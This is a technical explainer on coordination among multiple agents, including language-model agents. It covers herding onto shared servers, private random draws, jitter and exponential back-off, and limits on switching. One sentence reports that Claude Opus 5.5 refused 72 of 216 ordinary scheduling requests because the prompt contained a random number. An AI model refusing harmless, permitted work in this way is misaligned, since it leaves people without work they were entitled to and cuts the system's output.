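With a shared identifier, the instruction reduced the correlation but did not remove it. 61% of GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous, compared with 18% expected from independent agents at the same rate, and for Gemini the figures were 69% and 40%. Sharing an identifier raised the loss by 0.17 in both models before the instruction, and by 0.12 in GPT-6 Sol and 0.06 in Gemini after it. The instruction gave the agents a reason to look for randomness, but the only identifier in the prompt was still the same for everyone.

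The field's name also affected the results. When Ezaki and colleagues changed it from "agent_id" to "record_id", which sounds less like the agent's own label, sharing the identifier raised GPT-6 Sol's loss by only 0.09, but 59% of its groups were unanimous. Gemini mostly stopped participating. When each agent saw its own identifier alongside a shared record identifier, both models relied mainly on the agent's own identifier, and losses stayed close to those with private identifiers alone.

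Mixing models may offer less protection than it appears to, although Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups. Given the same identifier, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen independently. GPT-6 Luna followed the identifier less closely, and only 33% of its groups with a shared identifier were unanimous.

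### Two servers, nine jobs

The participation task has a stated target for the whole group. In many real systems, each agent only tries to get its own work done. Ezaki and colleagues studied this case in their experiment with simulated servers, using answers they collected in October 2026.

Sixteen agents each have four rounds to complete one job. In every round, an agent can send its job to server A, send it to server B or wait. Server A can complete six jobs per round, and server B can complete two. If a server receives more jobs than it can complete, it accepts jobs at random up to its capacity, and the remaining agents must try again.

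Language-model agents moved together even in a test without any failure. In each of the 12 groups of GPT-6 Luna agents that saw the previous round's request counts, all 16 agents first chose A. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, which had been idle, and the eight that remained all went back to A. When the counts were hidden, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and jobs finished sooner.

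In the main experiment, server A is down for the first two rounds and then recovers. The status report runs two rounds late, so it lists A as unavailable until the deadline. The agents have to discover that A has recovered and then share the two servers sensibly.

To study discovery, Ezaki and colleagues used code to make the choices in the first two rounds, so that every group started from the same history. In the third round, 12 agents remained. With only the basic instructions, or with a reminder of the reporting rules, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in 1,152 decisions. A 69-word explanation of how A could recover led some agents to try it, but the effect depended on the layout of the report. With the more detailed layout, 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents tried A.

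Haiku groups explored more than Luna groups but sent almost every job to server A, and they completed an average of 6.1 of the eight jobs the servers could handle. Luna groups used both servers and completed 7.5.

### Three benchmarks for the final round

The last round is the clearest test of how agents divide the work. Nine jobs are left, and there is no time for another attempt. A can complete six jobs and B can complete two. The nine prompts are identical, and each includes a record of a successful request to A in the previous round. No agent can see what the others are choosing.

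If m agents choose A and the other 9 − m choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2)

If they coordinate, the nine agents can complete at most eight jobs, which requires six or seven of them to choose A and the rest to choose B. If all nine choose A, they complete six jobs and B goes unused.

The independent-choice benchmark assumes that every agent chooses A with the same probability p. At the best p, moving one agent from B to A is as likely to add a completed job as to lose one. The move adds a job if at most five of the other eight agents are at A, because A has room and B is full without the moved agent. It loses a job if seven or eight of the others are at A, because A is full and the move leaves a place at B empty. If exactly six are at A, the move makes no difference. The probabilities of a gain and a loss are equal, at about 34% each, when p ≈ 0.741.

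| Agents at A | Jobs completed | Probability at p = 0.741 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 7% |
| 8 | 7 | 21% |
| 6 or 7 | 8 | 54% |
| 5 | 7 | 13% |
| 4 or fewer | 6 or fewer | 6% |

Multiplying the jobs in each case by its probability gives an average of 7.40, which is the benchmark.

Agents that care only about their own job would choose A more often than p = 0.741, because at that probability a request to A succeeds 86% of the time and a request to B 71%. The two success rates become equal, at 81%, when p ≈ 0.81. This equilibrium yields 7.29 jobs, only about 0.11 fewer than the best independent odds.

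These benchmarks assume that agents know the capacities and the number of remaining jobs. The prompts stated that 16 agents had started but not that nine were left.

### Acting on the same good news

Ezaki and colleagues tested five models on this final-round task, with 24 groups per model. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and completed about six jobs per group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but sent 147 of 216 requests to the smaller one, and its groups completed an average of 4.88 jobs. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 crowded onto A even with a medium amount of reasoning.

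Everyone choosing A is not an equilibrium, because each agent has a 6-in-9 chance of completing its job there but would be certain to complete it if it alone moved to B. The agents were right that A was working again, but they lost capacity because they all responded in the same way.

Shared choice probabilities are enough to account for the average loss. For 72 versions of the final round, Ezaki and colleagues estimated the probability of each choice from 11 groups, then predicted how many jobs a twelfth group would complete if its agents chose independently with those probabilities. In the 34 versions where agents did not all make the same choice, the average number of jobs completed differed from the prediction by an average of 0.056.

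Telling the agents that nine of them remained did not reliably help. Haiku still chose A every time. Luna's share of requests to A rose from 71% to 92% in one report layout and fell from 100% to 80% in the other.

### The same numbers, grouped differently

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, in a field called "private_draw", without explaining what it was for. Any improvement could come from the agents receiving different inputs, or from the mere presence of a number changing how they answer.

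A regrouping test separates these causes. The researchers generated 24 numbers and showed each one to nine agents. In one condition, the nine agents with the same number formed a group. In another, the nine agents in each group all had different numbers. Both conditions used the same 216 prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
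|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The entries are the average number of jobs completed in the final round. For Sol and Gemini, different numbers brought the result close to the benchmark of 7.40, and the improvements remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sol made 160 of 216 requests to A when groups shared a number and 158 when they did not. Its average choice hardly changed, but its groups completed about two more jobs with different numbers.

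Sol did worse with a common number than with no number. In 17 of 24 groups, every agent chose A and the group completed six jobs, as before. In the other seven, most agents chose B and the group completed only two to four jobs.

A private random number cannot spread the work if the model ignores it or refuses the request because of it. Luna and Haiku almost entirely ignored the number. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not part of the regrouping test, refused 72 of 216 requests when the prompt included a private number, and its groups completed 5.71 jobs.

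Even Sol used the number in a way a designer could not have predicted. In a separate test, it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose B in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was 0.7 or higher. These tests also used a field name that hinted at a random draw, and they do not show whether any other private label would work as well.

### Partial and complete rules

If agents ignore their random numbers, the remedy is to tell them how to use the numbers. Ezaki and colleagues tried two rules. Under the partial rule, agents with numbers below 0.22 (roughly two in nine agents) had to choose B, and the rest could decide for themselves. The complete rule kept the requirement for B but made the rest choose A.

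In an initial test of the partial rule, the prompts did not say that nine agents remained. The rule raised Haiku's result from 6.00 jobs to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25. All the Luna agents with low numbers went to B as instructed, but 47 of the 87 that were free to choose also went there, leaving almost three of A's six places empty on average.

A later test with 24 groups stated that nine agents remained and compared both rules with a private number alone.

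| Model | Number only | Partial rule | Complete rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.38 | 7.46 | 7.46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 7.38 | 7.46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7.12 | 7.67 | 7.42 |

Luna did better with the partial rule this time, contrary to Ezaki and colleagues' prediction. Its result is above the benchmark of 7.40, a long-run average that a set of 24 groups can exceed by chance. But the partial rule had harmed Luna in the earlier test, so its effect depends on what the free agents do. The complete rule removes this dependence. Sol and Haiku followed it in every decision, and Luna broke it in only two of 216.

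Even if every agent follows the rule exactly, a group is not guaranteed eight jobs, because the number of agents that draw below 0.22 varies from group to group. In about 11% of groups, no agent does, and B stands idle. Over many groups, the complete rule would average 7.37 jobs. Raising the threshold to 0.26 would raise the average to 7.40, so small errors in the threshold make little difference here.

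### When crowding wastes nothing

Agents that all choose the same server do not always lose work. Suppose n jobs remain, server A can complete a jobs per round, server B can complete b, and there are h rounds left. If everyone keeps choosing A, the number of jobs that miss the deadline unnecessarily is

min[n, h(a + b)] − min[n, ha]

The first term is how much both servers could finish together, and the second is how much A could finish alone. The difference is zero when n is at most ha, because A can then finish everything before the deadline.

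Ezaki and colleagues tested the formula by changing one condition at a time.

| Jobs | Capacity of A and B | Rounds left | Predicted loss | Loss for Haiku | Loss for Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| 9 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 6 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 6 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Haiku always chose A and matched the prediction exactly. Luna lost less than predicted when A's capacity was three, because about 9% of its agents chose B. Even so, sharing the record of the successful request to A reduced the number of jobs Luna's groups completed in that setting from 4.71 to 3.75.

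The formula counts only missed deadlines. With two rounds left, agents crowded at A complete six jobs and then three, while agents that are well split complete eight and then one. All nine jobs are on time in both cases, but crowding delays two of them by a round. If delay is harmful in itself, the agents may still need to spread out.

### A procedure for deployed agents

Both experiments favour keeping the source of randomness outside the model. A designer can do this in four steps.

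1. Draw the random number in trusted code. An identifier is a poor substitute, because agents may share it or it may contain a date. The generators must also start from different seeds, since two generators with the same seed produce the same numbers.
2. Give each agent its own number, and draw a new one for each decision. If agents keep their old numbers, a group with a bad split will repeat it every round.
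3. State a rule that covers every possible number, or let code apply the rule and pass the result to the agent. For the nine jobs, a number below 0.26 would mean B and any other number would mean A.
4. Test the agents by regrouping the same prompts, first with a common number in each group and then with different numbers.

Letting code make the final choice avoids refusals and misread instructions. The model can still make judgements, such as whether a job is urgent or a server has recovered. Ezaki and colleagues suggested making random selections in code in some cases, but did not test this.

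A single program that can see all the waiting jobs can do better than independent draws by assigning exactly seven to A and two to B. Ezaki and colleagues propose comparing an AI coordinator with a simple scheduler of this kind. Private draws are more useful when no program can see all the jobs, although someone must still estimate the capacities and the number of agents to set the threshold.

The regrouping test takes little work when agents choose at the same time without seeing one another, because a tester can record several answers to each prompt and combine the same answers into different groups. If groups with different numbers do better than groups sharing a number, at the same average rates, the numbers are separating the agents' choices. If both arrangements do equally badly, the model may not be using the number. An average rate far from the target suggests a biased input or the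 wrong threshold, as with the identifiers that started with the time.

A system that keeps running needs retesting, even after a successful test. Ezaki and colleagues repeatedly gave GPT-6 Luna the same final-round prompt, without the success record, over less than two weeks. The share of requests to A ranged from 27% to 52% under the same model name.

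## How to spread actions over time with random delays

Agents that divide themselves sensibly between servers can still overload one if they all arrive in the same second. Random delays, or jitter, can spread out their arrivals, but only if the delays are long enough for the number of agents and the speed of the resource. Many systems use delays that are far too short.

### How agents come to act at the same moment

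The simplest cause of synchrony is a shared clock. Operators schedule backups for midnight and updates for the start of the hour, and electric cars begin charging when a cheap tariff starts. A power cut or software update can also restart thousands of devices together, and any task they then repeat at the same interval stays synchronised. Similarly, if a server refuses requests from a hundred agents at once and each tries again after exactly two seconds, all hundred requests arrive together again.

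Agents that start at different times can also fall into step if using a shared resource together changes when each agent next acts.

### Routers that drift into step

In 1992, Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson sent test packets from Berkeley to MIT in runs of a thousand, at roughly one packet a second. At least 3% of the packets in each run disappeared, with losses recurring about every 90 seconds. In *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (1994), they traced the losses to routers, the machines that forward internet traffic. Every 90 seconds, routers on the path exchanged updates about available routes at about the same time, and packets went missing while the routers processed the updates.

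Floyd and Jacobson explained the alignment with a model. In one simulation, 20 routers each wait about 121 seconds between updates, and handling one message takes 0.11 seconds. Each router follows three steps:

1. When its timer runs out, it sends its own update, which takes 0.11 seconds of work.
2. If updates from other routers arrive while it is busy, it spends 0.11 seconds on each of those too.
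3. It resets its timer only when all this work is done.

Suppose router B's timer runs out while router A is still busy with its own update. Both then have the same two messages to handle, so they finish and reset their timers together, forming a cluster. A cluster of ten spends 1.1 seconds on messages each round, while a router on its own spends 0.11. The cluster therefore falls about one second further behind the single routers each round, and it absorbs any router whose turn comes just after its own. At that rate, it would pass through the whole cycle in about 120 rounds, or four hours.

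Jitter can break a cluster up, but only if one router's timer runs out at least 0.11 seconds before the next one's, so that the first router finishes and resets alone. If each timer varies at random by up to R seconds in either direction, a cluster of i routers loses its first member in a given round with probability

[1 − 0.11/(2R)]^i

provided R is above 0.055. Below that, the cluster never breaks up.

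| Variation R (seconds) | A pair separates | A cluster of 20 loses a member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Never | Never |
| 0.1 | 20% of rounds | 1 round in 9 million |
| 1.1 | 90% of rounds | 36% of rounds |
| 60.5 | 99.8% of rounds | 98% of rounds |

With a variation of 0.1 seconds, simulated routers that started at different times ended up in a single cluster, and the formula implies that the cluster would take about 30 years to lose one member. Floyd and Jacobson found that a variation of ten times the processing time, here 1.1 seconds, was enough for a wide range of settings, but they recommended a much larger variation of half the interval in either direction. They also found that adding a single router can turn a well-spread group into a fully synchronised one. A test on a smaller group may therefore show no problem, as with learning rules.

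The packet losses were measured, but the explanation and the thresholds come from the model. The advice reached practice in the 1998 standard for RIP, a common routing protocol, which requires routers either to run their 30-second timer from a clock that processing cannot delay or to vary the interval by up to five seconds. An independent clock stops routers from drifting into synchrony but does not separate routers that started together.

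### The price of uncoordinated access

Even well-chosen random timing wastes some capacity. The classic example is slotted ALOHA, a method for sharing a radio channel that grew out of a network built at the University of Hawaii around 1970. It divides time into equal slots. A message gets through if only one station transmits in that slot, but if two or more transmit, all their messages are lost.

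Suppose that N stations each transmit in a slot with probability p, independently. The chance that exactly one does so is

N p (1 − p)^(N−1)

The chance that exactly one of N stations transmits in a slot is highest when each transmits with probability p = 1/N, which gives an average of one transmission per slot. The success rate is then (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is 50% for two stations, 39% for ten, and approaches 1/e, or 37%, as N grows. A scheduler that gave each slot to one station could fill every slot, so with many stations the lack of coordination wastes about 63% of the channel's capacity. Without common slots, a message can also collide with one that started just before or after it, and the maximum falls to 18% of capacity.

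The stations reach a 37% success rate only if they know how many others want to transmit. With G transmissions per slot on average, the share of slots that carry a successful transmission in a large group is G e^(−G), which is 15% at G = 3 and 3% at G = 5. Stations whose transmissions fail try again, which raises G and causes more failures. To recover, the stations have to transmit less often as the channel gets busier.

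The 37% ceiling applies only when simultaneous attempts make each other fail. If a server accepts one of several simultaneous requests, 37% is instead the share of slots wasted at G = 1, as it was for places that each hold one agent. If the server can queue the extra requests, crowding delays them but wastes no capacity.

### Exponential back-off with jitter

Agents that do not know how many others are waiting can infer from repeated failures that the resource is crowded. Exponential back-off turns each failure into a longer wait:

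1. The agent sends its request.
2. If the request fails, the agent sets an upper limit for its wait. The limit might be one second after the first failure, and it doubles after each further failure up to a fixed cap.
3. The agent makes a private draw between zero and that limit, and waits that long.
4. It tries again, and repeats the procedure until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

The upper limits on the random delay are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds after the first five failures. Doubling the limit reduces the number of requests per second, and drawing each delay at random makes the agents retry at different times. With doubling alone, agents that failed together would wait exactly one second, then two, then four, and collide each time.

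Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, compared several versions in a simulation he published as *Exponential Backoff and Jitter* (2015). Each client read the same database record and then tried to update it, and the update failed if another client had changed the record in the meantime. If 100 clients made every attempt at the same time, only one would succeed in each round, so they would need 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 attempts altogether.

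In a simple model with network delays of about ten milliseconds, adding jitter to exponential back-off cut the number of calls from 100 clients by more than half and greatly shortened the time they took to finish. Drawing the wait from the whole range between zero and the limit ("full jitter") took fewer calls and much less time than drawing it from the upper half of that range ("equal jitter"). A third version, which drew each wait from a range based on the previous wait, finished slightly sooner than full jitter but made more calls. These results were not measured on Amazon's own traffic.

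Back-off also has a fairness problem. An agent that has failed five times may wait 16 seconds, while a newcomer waits at most one second after its first failure and may succeed first.

### One hundred agents and 15 requests a minute

*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested software that moves a conversation to another language-model provider when the first one fails. In an early version, 100 conversations lost their provider at the same moment and all switched to Google's Gemini, on a free plan that accepted 15 requests a minute. Agents whose requests were refused waited exactly two seconds and tried again. A hundred agents doing this send 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. The connection attempts eventually used up the test system's network sockets, and it crashed.

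Pandey and Singh conclude that exponential back-off with jitter is both necessary and sufficient to prevent such storms. Their version waits

min(30, 2^a + u) seconds

where a is 0 after the first failure and rises by one each time, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. Each request gets at most five retries.

This could not have cleared the backlog. At 15 requests a minute, 100 requests take 6.7 minutes, or six if the provider accepts 15 at once at the start of each minute. The five waits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, plus up to one second each, so every agent gives up within about 36 seconds, not counting the time the requests take. In that time the provider accepts 15 requests, or 30 if a new minute begins partway through. At least 70 of the 100 agents would fail.

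The random part is also too small. It spreads the first retry over one second and the fifth over at most five, so the agents still arrive in waves. If more retries were allowed, every agent would wait exactly 30 seconds from the sixth wait onwards, because 2^a is then above the cap of 30, and the formula would add no new randomness. Drawing the whole wait at random, after applying the cap, avoids this.

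The final tests, with 750 provider failures, ran without a dropped connection. But by then Pandey and Singh had replaced Gemini with Anthropic's Claude as the back-up provider. The results don't show that their back-off works against a limit of 15 a minute.

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a companion paper by the same two authors, describes the storm differently. In this version, a brief error at the provider triggers the storm, the agents retry after a fixed interval such as one second, and 25% of requests fail permanently. The paper also describes a script that runs 100 simulated agents under a limit of 15 requests a minute. It reports that back-off with jitter succeeded where fixed intervals failed, but gives no success rates or completion times. Both authors work for Metriqual, a company that runs this kind of routing software. The storm is a believable observation from a stress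 test, but the evidence that back-off with jitter fixes it is weak.

Pandey and Singh also point out that providers may charge for text they generated before a request failed, so each wave of retries can add to the bill without completing any work.

### How to choose the delay window

When the number of agents is known, a single random delay is simpler than repeated back-off. Each agent privately picks a random time within a window of length D and sends its request then. If N agents share a resource that serves μ requests a minute, D must be at least N/μ minutes, which is 6.7 minutes for the 100 agents.

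A window of exactly that length still leads to many refusals, because random arrivals bunch together. The table shows how often more than 15 of the 100 agents arrive in the same minute.

| Window (minutes) | Average arrivals per minute | Minutes with more than 15 arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | 15 | 43% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 18% |
| 10 | 10 | 4% |
| 12 | 8.3 | 0.9% |

The calculation is the same as for a reserve of empty places at the El Farol bar. If the resource accepts C requests per period, the designer looks for the average number of arrivals m that satisfies

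m + z√m = C

and sets the window to N/m periods. A z of about 1.6 allows overload in roughly one period in twenty. For C = 15, m is close to 10, so the window should be about ten minutes. For 10,000 agents and a limit of 1,500 requests a minute, about seven minutes is enough, because the reserve is proportionally smaller.

The next step is to compare the window with the longest wait users will accept. With a ten-minute window, the average agent waits five minutes and the last waits ten. A scheduler that released one request every four seconds would finish in 6.7 minutes with no refusals, so random timing adds a little over three minutes. If users will wait only two minutes, the provider can serve about 30 of the 100 agents in that time, whatever delays are chosen. The operator then has to buy a higher limit, spread the agents over several providers, or turn most of them away immediately.

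When the number of agents is unknown, back-off can reach a suitable window only if its cap is high enough. A one-second window grows to 1,024 seconds, or about 17 minutes, after ten doublings. With a cap of 30 seconds and full jitter, the average wait never exceeds 15 seconds, so 100 waiting agents keep sending about 400 requests a minute.

Some of that waste may be harmless if the provider does not count refused requests against the limit. In that case, even agents that retry every two seconds all get through in six minutes, after about 8,600 refusals. But if refused requests do count, constant retrying can keep the limit exhausted indefinitely, so operators need to know which rule their provider applies.

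Agents can still act together even when the window is well chosen. Devices that restart at the same time may take the same seed from the clock and so draw the same delay. A server may also tell every refused agent to come back in 60 seconds, and agents that follow this exactly will return together. Each agent should add its own random delay to the time the server gives.

### Training jobs behind a shared power cap

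Retry storms begin with an outside event. Le Roux Tardif (2026), in *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, asks whether AI training jobs could synchronise without one, as the routers did. Each training step takes two to six seconds. The chips first compute at nearly full power, then draw much less while they exchange results. Many data centres install more chips than their power supply could run at full load, and slow the chips down when total demand exceeds a cap. The slowdown delays jobs that are computing but has little effect on jobs that are exchanging results, because those depend on network speed.

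The proposed coupling depends on how quickly the cap reacts. Suppose job A starts computing slightly before job B. While both compute, demand exceeds the cap, and the control system slows them after a short delay. When A finishes computing, the slowdown continues for the same delay but affects only B, so B falls further behind A.

With a delay of nearly a full step, the slowdown caused by one step arrives as the next one begins. A starts computing first, so the slowdown affects A while B is still exchanging results. A loses part of its lead, and the jobs move closer together in time. In Le Roux Tardif's analysis, the effect changes from pushing the jobs apart to pulling them together when the delay reaches half a step, which is one to three seconds for these jobs. Electrical controls that react within milliseconds are fast enough to avoid pulling the jobs together, but systems that check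 power only every few seconds may not be.

In simulations of 800 jobs, total power swung about 25 times as much in the attractive case as it did with independent jobs. With a short delay, it swung about 17% less than with independent jobs.

A short delay does not completely prevent nearly identical jobs from synchronising. With a delay of a quarter of a step, simulated jobs settled into three groups evenly spaced around the cycle. The average-arrow measure of alignment was only about 0.04, yet total power swung about eight times as much as it would for independent jobs. The groups disappeared when the jobs' step rates differed by about 4%. Le Roux Tardif finds that no delay prevents every kind of grouping, but a wider spread of rates makes all of them harder to form.

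Running jobs at different rates reduces output. Le Roux Tardif estimates that a job running 4% away from its best rate loses about 4% of its useful work, so a deliberate spread of 4% would reduce the site's throughput by roughly the same share. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate and leaves out the work of managing the schedule. A site with a varied mix of jobs may already have enough spread without losing any more output.

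These results come from theory and simulation, with no data from a real facility. The simple rule about delays also failed when the cap slowed jobs severely. The simulated jobs kept perfectly steady rates, while real ones pause, fail and restart, which might prevent them from synchronising. Le Roux Tardif proposes a direct test. Two jobs behind one fast-reacting cap should drift out of sync, and if they do not, the mechanism is wrong.

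### When jitter destroys an even stagger

Sharing a resource does not always synchronise agents. *Anonymous sharing is pairwise phase-blind* (Le Roux Tardif, 2026) studies training jobs that regularly pause to save a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, to shared storage. Engineers sometimes assume that jobs whose saves collide will keep colliding. Le Roux Tardif proves that a collision between two identical jobs leaves the gap between them unchanged.

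For example, suppose a save takes ten seconds alone, and job B starts four seconds after job A. When B arrives, A has six seconds of work left. The two jobs now share the storage and each runs at half speed, so A needs another 12 seconds and finishes at second 16. By then B has done six seconds' worth of work. It does the remaining four at full speed and finishes at second 20, still four seconds after A.

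Simulated groups of up to 32 jobs did not lock together either. Saves still bunched at times, and the peaks were higher than independent timing would produce. With 32 jobs under heavy load, 15 or more saved at once about 0.1% of the time, whereas the equivalent threshold for independent jobs was nine. Le Roux Tardif suggests that operators who see large, repeated bursts should look for outside causes, such as jobs starting together, saving after the same number of steps or restarting after a shared failure.

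An operator can prevent collisions by staggering the saves, or spacing them evenly. In one simulation of eight jobs, each save took about 4% as long as the computing period between a job's saves. Even spacing left a gap of about 9% of a computing period between the end of one job's save and the start of the next job's. If every computing period takes exactly the same time, the saves stay evenly spaced forever.

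Small random variations in computing time quickly cause saves to overlap. The table shows the chance that no two saves have overlapped, for two sizes of variation.

| Standard deviation of computing time | After 10 cycles | After 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 60% |

The variations accumulate because each job starts its next computing period when its last save ends, so a delay in one cycle carries over to later ones. The gap between two neighbouring jobs therefore follows a random walk, and after k cycles it has typically changed by √(2k) times the variation in one cycle. If that variation is 1%, the gap typically changes by 10% over 50 cycles, which is more than the whole margin. With 32 jobs, the margin is only about 2%, and the first overlap typically comes within one cycle.

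These figures also come from a model, one in which the power cap never takes effect. Le Roux Tardif does not settle what happens to a stagger when the cap does take effect. He expects large sites to depend on restoring the spacing often, because they cannot make the margin wide enough.

The random walk suggests that saving each job at fixed clock times would also help, though he does not test this. A late save would not postpone the next one, so delays could not build up. Adding deliberate jitter to every interval would erase the stagger faster. An operator who can assign time slots should therefore hold the jobs to them, and use wide random delays only where nobody can assign slots.

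## How to limit what each agent may take or change

Distributed limits reduce how much each agent can do but, unlike random draws and delays, don't make agents act differently from each other. A limit on switching restricts how readily an agent changes options, which helps when a crowd swings back and forth between them. A limit on quantity or rate restricts how much an agent takes or how many requests it sends, which helps when excess demand can damage or block a resource.

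### Correcting part of an imbalance

Suppose 100 drivers use two identical roads and 60 of them are on road A, ten more than an even split. A switching limit allows only enough drivers to move each day to remove a share k of the excess. If drivers know the current split, then

Excess tomorrow = (1 − k) × excess today

The excess shrinks whenever k is between 0 and 2. At k = 0.5 it halves every day, and at k = 1 it disappears after one day. Between 1 and 2, drivers overcorrect, but by less each time.

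Now suppose the traffic figures are one day older. The rule becomes

Excess tomorrow = excess today − k × excess yesterday

and the excess shrinks only when k is below 1. The table starts from an excess of ten on two successive days. Negative numbers mean that road B has the excess.

| Day | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
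| 2 | 5 | 0 | −10 | −14 |
| 3 | 3.1 | −2.5 | −10 | −11.6 |
| 4 | 1.9 | −2.5 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | −1.3 | 10 | 19.1 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 12.9 |

At k = 1, the roads are balanced on day 1, but the figures still show ten drivers too many on A. Ten more drivers therefore leave A, and drivers keep trying to correct imbalances that no longer exist.

The thresholds come from solutions in which the excess is multiplied by the same number λ every day. This requires λ² − λ + k = 0, so λ = [1 ± √(1 − 4k)]/2. Up to k = 1/4, both values of λ are positive numbers below 1, and the excess fades without oscillating. Above 1/4, the values are complex numbers of size √k, so the excess swings between the roads, and the swings shrink only if k is below 1.

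Older information requires smaller corrections.

| Extra age of the information (rounds) | Imbalance shrinks if k is below | No oscillation if k is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 |

Drivers can decide at random whether to switch roads, so nobody needs to choose which ones move. With the travel times from the commuting experiment, a 60–40 split makes road A 16 minutes slower. If each driver on the slower road switches with probability equal to the difference in minutes divided by 160, about six of the 60 move. Close to an even split, this rule gives k ≈ 1/2. If the information is one day older, the largest k that avoids oscillation is about 1/4, which requires dividing by 320 instead. k plays the same role for the whole crowd as the step size does within a single learner.

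A limit on switching slows adaptation. If road A closes and each driver may switch with a probability of at most 5% a day, about half of A's drivers are still trying to use it two weeks later. A designer can exempt outright failures from the limit, but then all of A's drivers move to B at once.

### Why rare switching is not enough

A simpler limit would let agents reconsider only occasionally and move to the better option whenever they do. *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information* (Fischer and Vöcking, 2005) shows that this rule does not stop the oscillation, however often the agents' information is updated. In the paper's model, many agents, each with a negligible amount of traffic, choose routes through a network. They reconsider at random times, using a bulletin board that lists the delay on every link and is updated only periodically.

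Scherrer, Legner and colleagues (2020), in *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures*, give exact formulas for a similar case with two equal paths. Each agent reconsiders r times per unit of time on average, and the information is always T old. When the load becomes even, the agents do not find out for another T. Until then, a path that already has half the traffic keeps gaining, while the other path's half shrinks by a factor of e^(−rT). The largest share on one path is therefore

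1 − ½e^(−rT)

and a full cycle lasts (2/r) ln(2e^(rT) − 1).

| Average reviews per agent during the delay (rT) | Share on one path swings between | Length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.5% and 50.5% | 4.0 T |
| 0.1 | 45% and 55% | 3.8 T |
| 0.6 | 27% and 73% | 3.2 T |
| 1 | 18% and 82% | 3.0 T |

Limiting how often agents reconsider makes the swings smaller. This may be enough where swings of a few per cent do no harm and the agents reconsider at different times. The swings persist because agents leave the slower path at the same rate whether it is one minute slower or twenty.

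Oscillations can die out if an agent's chance of switching depends on how much it expects to gain, as in the rule of dividing the time difference by 160. Fischer and Vöcking proved that such rules lead the traffic to an equilibrium if the updates are frequent enough. They say that oscillation is harder to avoid when delay rises more steeply with traffic or when the information can be older. If either the steepness or the maximum age doubles, a designer should expect to make agents roughly half as likely to switch for the same expected gain.

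*Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) simulates traffic without a limit. Drivers used averaged travel times to choose between a freeway with a stalled vehicle in one lane and a slower bypass. Whenever congestion pushed drivers onto the bypass, oscillations developed, and the travel times on the two routes did not become equal.

Agents may not accept a switching limit voluntarily. Scherrer and colleagues prove that if everyone else follows such a gradual rule, a selfish agent does better by switching more eagerly. They propose that network operators enforce stability, either by limiting how fast traffic moves between paths or by charging for each switch.

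### Sending work to servers with old load reports

Agents can also limit how many options they consider. In *How Useful is Old Information?*, Mitzenmacher studied tasks that arrive at random and each join the queue at one of many servers. A bulletin board shows the length of every queue but updates only every T units of time, where one unit is the average time a server needs for a task. Mitzenmacher compared three strategies: choosing a server at random, joining the shortest queue on the board, and joining the shortest queue among two or three servers picked at random.

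Joining the shortest queue worked best when the information about queue lengths was current. Even a short delay in that information made it worse than choosing a server at random, especially when the servers were busy. Over a wide range of delays, the best of these methods was to pick two servers at random and join the one with the shorter reported queue. Purely random choice was best only when the information was very old. The pattern was similar with eight servers and with 100.

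The reason is a limit on how many tasks one server can receive. Suppose the board shows five of 100 servers as idle, and 90 tasks arrive per unit of time. If every task goes to one of those five, each receives 18 tasks per unit of time and completes one. If the board is not updated for ten units, each of their queues grows to about 170 tasks.

If each task can choose between only two random servers, the chance that at least one of them is among the five is about 10%. Each of the five then receives about 1.8 tasks per unit of time, and its queue after ten units is about eight tasks. In general, a task that can choose among d of n servers goes to any particular one with probability at most d/n, so no server receives tasks at more than d times the average rate. This also explains why two choices work better than three over much of the range. A third choice helps when the board is accurate, but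 lets more tasks crowd onto the same server when it is not.

Mitzenmacher found that varying the age of the information can also reduce herding. When every task used figures of the same age, joining the queue listed as shortest still worked poorly. When ages varied at random around the same average, all the methods that used the board did much better, because tasks that arrived together used different figures and went to different queues, and some had nearly current information. An operator could create similar variety by updating agents at different times.

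Mitzenmacher reports that the developers of TranSend, a working system that also used periodic load updates, at first saw "rapid oscillations in queue lengths". They essentially solved this by adding each newly assigned task to the posted load immediately instead of waiting for the next update. This works well where all tasks can write to a shared record, but agents without one need another method, such as choosing between two servers picked at random.

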